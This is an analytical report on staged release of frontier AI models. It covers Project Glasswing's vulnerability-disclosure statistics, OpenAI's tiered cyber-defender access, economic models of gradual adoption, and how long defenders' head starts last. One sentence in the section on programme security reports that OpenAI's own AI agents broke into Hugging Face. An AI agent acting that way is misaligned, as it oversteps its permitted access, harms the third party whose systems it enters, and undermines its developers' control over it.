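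Anthropic itself runs the search for flaws in open-source software, so figures are available for almost every step. A model proposes a candidate flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who decide whether and how to fix it. Some maintainers ask for reports without this check. By 22 May the model had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and reviewers had examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws rated high or critical, including some that no reviewer had checked, and maintainers had patched 75 of them.

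The totals across all severity levels show how the work progressed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), quotes the dashboard's May figures for reports and patches. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
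| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patches that users have installed | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Some of that backlog is harmless, since maintainers may have fixed a flaw without announcing it or decided that it does not matter. The backlog may also include false alarms, because 3,225 of the November reports were sent without an outside check. Even more candidate flaws were still waiting to be reported. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real.

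Anthropic reported that patching a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average. Only 75 of 530 had been patched at the time, so that average presumably reflects the quicker fixes. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. From January 2027, Anthropic will try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and will attach a candidate patch where it has one.

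Companies scanning their own code patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these firms fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because the severity of those flaws is unknown, but it suggests that a defender's control over the code can matter more than early access to the best model.

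In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few had led to patches, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this objection by including a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the details. Anyone can later use the hash to check that the details Anthropic publishes are the ones it recorded, though not that the flaw was real or serious.

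VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues from that ledger that the programme has mostly burdened maintainers. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 for the same date is a better measure of patches because it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to a report. VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying, having risen from two in September to 1,670 in November. Although Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, a total this high is consistent with Bagnall's account of repeated discovery. A finding that waits months for review may no longer give defenders a lead over attackers.

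The quality of the reports also varies. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans through a service called OSS Scanner, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet judged the other nine.

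### OpenAI's broader route

OpenAI admitted more people but gave most of them a smaller advantage. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a wider scheme that followed the restricted release of GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders who passed checks on their identity and purpose met fewer refusals on tasks such as analysing malware or testing patches. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised simulated attacks.

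OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a published flaw in React. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. For a vetted defender, it wrote one and tested it on a test server, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for running it against a live site. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Most members of Trusted Access therefore gained permission to use a capability that the publicly sold model already had behind safeguards, whereas Glasswing's first members had a model that the public could not use at all.

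That summer OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and split Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's usual filters. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for advanced research and testing exploits. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* gives OpenAI's figures for how often each version completes advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

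| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters barely changed Sol's behaviour on these requests, which suggests that nearly all of the refusals come from its training. Blue may still help with the ordinary defensive work OpenAI recommends it for, because this measure does not cover that work. The most permissive model is also not always the most useful, since GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than plain Sol at finding flaws and writing reports on them.

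Applicants to Daybreak must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about their use of the models. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into products and services. The programme can therefore reach well beyond its members. For example, a hospital with no security researchers could benefit as a customer of one of these firms. Anthropic allows something similar, but the end customer cannot give the model instructions directly.

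OpenAI's results are harder to assess than Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google has fixed them. They also reported more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. OpenAI has not named the system, and The Next Web notes that outsiders cannot track what happens to those reports.

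### Why access did not turn directly into protection

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, 2026), a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies five gaps between access and protection. The most basic is skill. A defender has to connect the model to its own systems and use it for hard tasks, such as searching for flaws or detecting intruders. Many operators of critical infrastructure lack the staff for this, so giving them access does not close the adoption gap. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and began sending engineers to work with the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

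High running costs widen the adoption gap. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and a defender with thousands of systems to check must pay that repeatedly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt compare this to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. They want governments to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the best ones. Credits solved the problem for Glasswing's early members, but it would be hard to give every hospital credits on that scale.

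The memo also faults the scope of both companies' programmes. Glasswing's launch partners were large technology firms, whose products are so widely used that fixing them helps almost everyone, but federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved. The June wave brought in more utilities and some government bodies, but it could do less about two other limits. Developers cannot see classified intelligence on which systems hostile states are targeting, and only the government can repair the software it maintains for its own use.

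A finished patch may do little for an organisation that cannot install it. Hospitals and utilities run their systems day and night, and installing a patch may interrupt them. If software makers publish five times as many patches, these operators have five times as many to consider, and attackers can learn from the extra patches too. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend that operators rank flaws by the threat they pose in practice and use other protections, such as isolating a machine, where patching is not feasible.

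On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found by auditing its code with OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, amid fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Although defenders had found the flaws and patched them at the source, site owners still had to rush to protect their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks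 remain elusive* (2026).

The last gap is the security of the programmes themselves. A model that only selected defenders may use is an attractive target, and a thief could try to steal it from the developer, its contractors or any member. Widening access helps more defenders, but it also creates more places where someone could steal or misuse the model. Because of this danger, Anthropic requires members of Red Team Access to use phishing-resistant logins, control outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Developers are also a source of risk. OpenAI spent part of the summer investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, although it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

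### What would have happened without the programme

Disclosures of serious flaws rose after April. In *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Glasswing may not explain all of the rise, because many firms were searching their code with public models, and within weeks of the Glasswing announcement OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos on security benchmarks. Mosk's comparison with Chinese and Russian firms outside Glasswing is better evidence of the effect of membership, but those firms may differ from members in other ways, including in their access to other American models. Disclosing a flaw also does not necessarily prevent an attack.

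Figures on actual attacks do not show whether staged release has prevented any. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws it could trace to Anthropic. That could be because the flaws were never very dangerous or because the patches came in time. Attackers exploited about 1% of all AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general, so the low number is not evidence that staged release worked especially well.

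Glasswing's effect is hard to judge because no one can observe the same months without it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Mozilla would presumably have found much the same flaws in Firefox, and volunteers would have faced a similar flood of reports. Glasswing's added benefit is the protection that reached users before attackers had a comparable model, and no one has measured it. High demand has slowed Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access, so it could get closer to an answer by comparing organisations it has admitted with similar ones still waiting for a decision. Both groups would have to report how many flaws they had patched and how quickly, which most of Glasswing's members have not done.

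## Time to learn and time to adjust: the economic case for going gradually

There could be reasons to release AI gradually even if nobody used it to attack anyone. A developer might discover a harm while it affects only a few people, and workers whose jobs AI can do would have longer to find other work. Economists have formally modeled both arguments. The arguments bear mainly on the fifth premise, which compares the harm that staging avoids with the benefits it delays.

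### What a small wave can reveal

Suppose a model harms one user in 10,000, perhaps by giving dangerously wrong advice about a drug. If every user runs the same risk, and one user's luck has no bearing on another's, the chance that at least one of the first N users comes to harm is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance of harm to each user. One user avoids harm with probability 1 − p, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N.

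| Users in the wave | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

If a model harms one in 10,000 users, a wave of 30,000 users has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, and about three people would be harmed on average. Releasing the model to 100 million people at once could harm up to 10,000, though fewer if the developer noticed the first cases and withdrew the model quickly. For a harm that affects a fraction p of users, a 95% chance of seeing a case takes roughly 3/p users, so a harm ten times as rare needs a wave ten times as large.

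The developer still has to recognise that the model caused the harm, which is easy if the harm is bizarre but hard if it is common. Suppose one person in 1,000 suffers the same harm every year for reasons unrelated to AI. About 30 of the 30,000 users would then have suffered it anyway, give or take five or six, so three extra cases caused by the model would not stand out.

Some harms also take time to appear. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) model buyers of a new product who keep discovering its faults as long as they own it, so how fast people learn depends on how many have already adopted it. A developer can therefore partly make up for a small wave by watching it for longer. But if a fault takes a year to appear, developers won't find it in the first month, even with a very large wave.

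The formula also assumes that the first users face the same risk as everyone else, and in a staged rollout they usually don't. Suppose the bad drug advice reaches one member of the public in 10,000 but only one security engineer in a million, because engineers rarely ask a work tool about their medication. If the first 30,000 users are all security engineers, there is a 3% chance that any of them will get the bad advice. The developer would probably see no cases and might take that as evidence of safety.

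Other harms depend on how many people use the model. One forged news article changes very little, but if millions of people can produce forgeries, readers may stop believing genuine articles. A wave of users scattered across the country would not reveal this effect, however long the developer watched them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A developer might learn more about these harms by giving a model to everyone in one town than to the same number of people in different places.

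### When waiting is enough to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman make the best-known economic argument for gradual adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Their model economy has many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous. If it does, every sector using it starts to suffer damage after an unpredictable delay, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Only some of those sectors can then go back to the old technology.

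A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, decides when each sector should switch. If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch once:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology now. On the right, μ is the probability the planner currently assigns to a disaster coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the size of the loss. A sector that cannot switch back permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of δ times the new technology's output, with later years discounted at the rate ρ.

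If sectors could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero. The planner would then adopt the new technology as soon as it was better, and drop it if disaster struck. The case for going slowly in this model therefore comes entirely from damage that society cannot undo. Acemoglu and Lensman give a possible example: language models in secondary schools, which schools might be unable to remove even after finding that they harm learning.

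As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Applying their formula every ten years gives these figures for a new technology that improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year:

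| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slightly earlier for the technology that improves faster, because it soon becomes much better than the old one. But by year 30 its adoption has fallen behind, and it takes about 15 years longer to reach every sector. This is due to the term ρ − g_N in the formula's denominator. Damage grows along with the technology, and so do the losses of a stuck sector. Each unit of annual damage, growing forever at 2.6%, has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71 units. At 3.8% growth, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500 units. Faster growth also increases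 the technology's benefits, but a delay loses only the benefits from the years of waiting, while a disaster can leave a sector with permanent damage.

This result reverses when damage is smaller than the technology's own output. Adoption should still be gradual then, but faster for a faster-growing technology. The result also depends on some extreme discounting, since the 3.8% case is very close to the 4% limit at which future output becomes infinitely valuable and the model breaks down.

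The timescale of decades also depends on the inputs. If a coming disaster took two years on average to appear instead of 20, the 2.6% technology would, under the same formula, reach every sector in under 12 years instead of about 43. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge how uncertain the numbers are. They got the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulators could prevent misuse.

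The model's most important assumption for staged rollout is that beliefs improve with time alone. In the 2.6% case, the planner allows no adoption for about 18 years, yet the probability it assigns to a coming disaster falls by more than half. The planner would have learned nothing more from a small first wave. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They leave experiments with early adopters to later work.

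### When only use teaches

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods, and society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

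Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. If society learned nothing from adopting, it should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the chance is 30%, society learns from full adoption in the first period whether AI is harmful, and second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2). In the second, society keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which has a 70% chance, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The total is a gain of 0.43, so society should adopt everywhere at once despite the expected first-period loss. In this example, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm, and partial adoption is never best because it provides weaker evidence and delays the benefits.

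The case for going gradually returns if society can never reduce its use of AI, because it would then be stuck with whatever it adopted in the first period, even if AI proved harmful. With the same benefit and damage, full adoption is best below a 15% chance of harm. At 20%, society should start with about 69% of the economy, and at 25% with half. (These figures come from maximising Gans's payoff expressions directly, because two of the solved formulas in the 2024 draft contain algebra mistakes.) The first wave is still very large at half of the economy because evidence in this model grows only in proportion to use.

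The detection formula suggests that much smaller waves can be enough. For a harm that strikes users independently, a trial with 30,000 out of 100 million people provides nearly all the evidence a developer needs to know that the harm exists. Gans's proportional rule better fits harms like misinformation or unemployment, where a small trial reveals little. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans's article for a general audience, nonetheless recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while the damage can still be limited.

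The right assumption depends on the harm. Hacking ability is fairly easy to study in a laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's in simulated attacks. Laboratory tests would have been much less useful for predicting that Project Glasswing would overload volunteer maintainers. Anthropic learned that by running the programme, without making the model generally available, and would not have learned it by waiting.

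*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a later model that allows for both kinds of learning. Evidence can come from expanding the technology or from the passage of time, and sometimes it takes both, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years. A regulator must control a firm without knowing what the firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The firm may gain more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffer less if it fails, and it can't scale the technology back after expanding it.

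Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that depends on the date and on what the regulator has learned. The firm can expand up to the cap without penalty. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can do no better than to choose the firm's expansion path itself. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that its caution never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own path would. The regulator will also not later prefer to replace the cap with another rule.

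With AI models, a regulator might allow a million users in the first month and raise the limit if monitoring showed nothing alarming. This approach would be gradual and responsive to evidence, but it would not determine which million people got access.

### Workers who need time to move

Gradual change can also help when everybody knows exactly what a technology does. *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), by Nils Lehr of the International Monetary Fund and Pascual Restrepo of Yale University, models technologies that make the economy richer but replace some workers. Workers in the model have identical abilities but start in different jobs. A technology arrives that can do some of those jobs, and it gets cheaper every year. Wages in the affected jobs fall with its cost, while wages elsewhere rise. Displaced workers eventually find other work and share in the gains, but until then they are poorer, and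 many cannot borrow against their higher future income.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly workers can move to other kinds of work. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that speed from American workers who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and machine operators. By 2007 their incomes had grown 16% less than those of comparable workers in other jobs. The model matches this gap when only 2.7% of the affected workers move to other kinds of work each year. At that rate, leaving retirement aside, about three-quarters would still be in the same kind of job after ten years.

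Lehr and Restrepo then ask what a government should do if it cannot identify the losers and pay them directly. Their answer is a temporary tax on the technology, high at first and then phased out. The best rate depends on three things:

- how strongly the technology pushes down the wages of affected workers
- how much more those workers need an extra dollar than other people do
- how many of them have not yet moved

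The number who have not yet moved shrinks every year, which is why the tax should eventually disappear.

| Disruption | Loss to affected workers without a tax | Best tax | Effect of the tax on affected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs | 1% to 3% of lifetime welfare | 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, then falling | Removes the loss, with a gain of up to 1% |
| Competition from Chinese imports | 9.5% to 12% | 5% to 10% from 1991 to 2000, then falling | Reduces the loss to under 9% |

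The losses from imports were larger but more concentrated, since the affected workers made up only 1.6% of the American workforce. Lehr and Restrepo also apply the model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. They calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The sudden cut would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers could change jobs each year, but the actual figure was about 3%.

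These estimates are sensitive to how the model treats households. In the 2023 version, Lehr and Restrepo estimated the loss from automation at 6% to 8%, more than twice the later figure. The 2024 version includes new generations of workers, who begin their careers in jobs the technology has not affected, which shortens the disruption for each family.

Lehr and Restrepo reject the conclusion that AI should arrive more slowly in the cases they study. A small tax discourages only those uses of a technology that were barely worthwhile, so the economy loses very little, and the government can share out the revenue. Slower technical progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. In the earlier version, *Optimal Gradualism* (2023), they calculated that automation advancing at half the speed would have lowered overall welfare by 0.2%, even with no tax in place. The 2024 version also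 finds no gain from slower progress.

Staged rollout lies somewhere between the two policies. It restricts the use of a model that already exists, as a tax does, but it doesn't sort users by how much they would gain. A firm outside the first wave cannot get the model at any price, however valuable its use would be. The restriction also doesn't raise any money for displaced workers. If the developer charges more for scarce early access, it keeps the extra income.

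The timescales also don't match. At 2.7% a year, only about 1.2% of affected workers would change jobs during the 24-week head start that *The Oracle's Gambit* found best for defenders in its two-flaw game. A few months may be long enough to repair an important program but far too short for a clerk to train for another occupation. An announced delay of several years would give workers more time to prepare. In one scenario of the 2023 version, where households can save and borrow, the best policy shields workers from automation completely for six years so that they can build savings. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing the technology and promising to deploy it gradually six years later. No developer has proposed a delay that long, and rival developers would probably not wait.

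Paying the losers directly would be better than either policy, if governments could do it. In the model, there is no reason to restrict the technology if payments are perfectly targeted. The United States has a programme to assist workers who lose their jobs to trade, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rise by less than one cent for every dollar of income workers lose. The economic case for a gradual transition therefore depends partly on weak social insurance, and would be less persuasive in a country that supports displaced workers well.

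### A short pause before full deployment

In all of these models, delay has a modest cost, measured in lost output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead counts the lives lost to delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality, which a superintelligence might be able to cure or postpone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who oppose building such a system, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

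On this view, the harm from delay is the deaths of people whom an earlier superintelligence would have saved. A rough calculation, simpler than Bostrom's models, compares those deaths with the lives a pause might save. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths immediately, a one-month pause would lead to five million deaths. The world has a little over eight billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by more than seven points. If superintelligence could prevent only some deaths, or took years to do so, delay would lead to fewer deaths and a smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

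Bostrom's models also include progress in safety research, the quality of extra years of life, and discounting of the future. In many of them, people should accept even a high probability of catastrophe, and should move still faster if the interests of the worst off get extra weight. But for many settings Bostrom also finds a case for a delay at the end. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces, recommends moving quickly to the capability and "then pausing briefly before full deployment". This timing makes sense if safety work progresses fastest once researchers can test the finished system. A month of delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it occurs, so the delay should come when it reduces the risk most. Clark, summarizing the paper, adds that a pause at that stage is also risky.

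Bostrom's argument considers only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. Bostrom left that perspective for future work, and warned in an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timeline overall would also depend on other important factors. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Someone replied that concern for one's children does favour a longer timeline, but concern for one's parents favours a shorter one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument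 for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Present models are not superintelligent, and nobody thinks a four-week delay to GPT-5.6 Sol cost millions of lives. Only Bostrom's advice about when to pause carries over to them. A developer that plans to take a fixed amount of extra care may do better to finish the model and then delay its general release than to slow down its research. Staged rollout is one way to do this, and testing the model in-house during the pause is another.

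### Pace and order are separate choices

These models concern how quickly the use of a technology should grow, and none of them shows that a select group should get it first. Most would lead to the same conclusion if the developer picked the early users by lottery. Lehr and Restrepo's tax applies to every firm that uses the technology. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, but the argument for it doesn't depend on who has access in the meantime. A developer could also slow the pace without releasing in waves, by releasing smaller improvements to everyone.

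Proposals about pace had become common by autumn 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal study of the subject, cites *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Someone could accept every such proposal and still object to Glasswing, because agreeing that a powerful model should spread slowly doesn't settle whether Microsoft should have it before a small hospital.

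Acemoglu and Lensman come closest to recommending an order. In their model, the sectors with the lowest potential damage should adopt first. Private firms may not follow that order, because they ignore damage that falls on other people. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not change the order. A regulator could change it with a "regulatory sandbox", which allows any firm in a low-damage sector to use the technology at once and bars the dangerous sectors until a set date. Even this rule doesn't select individual organisations, since every firm in a permitted sector gets access on the same day.

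The sandbox is mostly consistent with what Anthropic did if the rule applies to uses instead of sectors. Applied to sectors, it seems to conflict with Glasswing's second wave, which gave priority to power, water and healthcare, where a failure would do some of the worst damage. But a water company that uses a model to search its own code for flaws takes a fairly small risk, as long as people check the results. Letting the same model run the pumps would be far more dangerous and harder to reverse, so by Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning that use should come last.

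Who should get access first therefore depends on the reason for going gradually. Apart from the rule about irreversible damage, the choices below are inferences from the arguments, not proven results.

| Reason for going gradually | Sensible choice for the first wave |
|---|---|
| Give defenders a head start | Organisations whose repairs protect many other people |
| Detect rare harms to individuals | A random sample of the people who will eventually use the model |
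| Detect harms that depend on scale | Everyone in one town or school district |
| Avoid irreversible damage | Any user, but only for uses that do little damage if they go wrong |
| Give workers time to adjust | Occupations whose workers can easily find other jobs |

A developer that chooses its first wave of users for defence could still learn about ordinary customers by adding a random sample of them to the wave, with the model's normal safeguards in place. Thirty thousand such users would be a tiny share of the eventual market and would add little to the risk of misuse.

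Random selection could also help measure the value of early access. If the developer drew lots whenever qualified defenders outnumbered places, those admitted and those still waiting would differ only by chance, so comparing them would be much more reliable.

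## How long a head start lasts

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before it ends. For any one software flaw, the second premise comes down to an inequality:

a + s + r + d < L

Here a is the time from the capability's first appearance until a defender gets access to it, including in-house testing and vetting. The defender then takes s to find the flaw, someone takes r to repair it, and users take d to install the repair. L is the imitation lag. The condition can hold for some flaws and not others, so the same head start may be long enough to fix a flaw in a web browser but too short to fix one in a hospital's scanners.

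### Why rivals need time to catch up

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to better chips, which gave about twice as much computation per dollar every two years, and better algorithms, which halved the computation needed about every nine months.

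Falling costs have two effects in their model. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first, and by the time smaller developers can afford it, the biggest spenders usually have something better.

Together, the two rates imply that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every six and a half months. If that held for today's models, a rival with half the leader's budget would catch up in six or seven months, and one with a tenth of it in a little under two years. This is a rough extrapolation from image recognition, though the cost of at least one language model fell at a similar rate. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to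 match it for a tenth of the price.

The calculation assumes that all developers know the same methods and train their own models. But leading labs keep their methods secret and spend more each year, which lengthens the lag. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the lag ends for everyone at once.

The performance effect may also help defenders after their first head start ends. By the time attackers get one model, defenders may already have the next, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use it to find flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This stops working once better models are no longer more useful. It may also fail where attack is much easier than defence. For example, defenders with a very good protein model might still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

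### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She argues against trying to contain a dangerous capability indefinitely. A rule aimed at the most advanced models can focus on a few very expensive computing clusters, but a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people every year as that capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

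Toner still favours modest delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because the buffer starts when experts can clearly see a capability coming, which may be well before any model has it. The buffer can therefore be longer than the head start, and organisations outside the first wave can use it too. Toner's suggestions include training for infrastructure operators and plans for recovering from major attacks, neither of which requires access to the newest model. Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years.

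Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what such preparation can include. They class staged release with measures that control who gets a capability, and expect all such measures to weaken as training gets cheaper. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and tries to reduce the harm, in three ways:

- avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, for example through a credible threat of prosecution
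- defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails
- remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example through backup systems and rapid repair plans

A hospital can practise working without its computers before anyone has found the flaw that will take them down. For that kind of preparation, a and s in the inequality are zero. The time gained by staging is more useful if someone uses it for all three.

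### The lag as measured in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview, and nearly matched it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*.

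Although Anthropic thus lost most of its lead over its closest rival, defenders may have kept theirs over attackers, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on servers it controlled and behind safeguards. The defenders' lead is at greater risk once an equally capable open-weight model appears, because its users can remove any safeguards.

Forecasts of when that would happen varied widely. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cited estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, were three to seven months behind American ones. In June, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, described an open equivalent of Mythos within 18 months as its pessimistic scenario.

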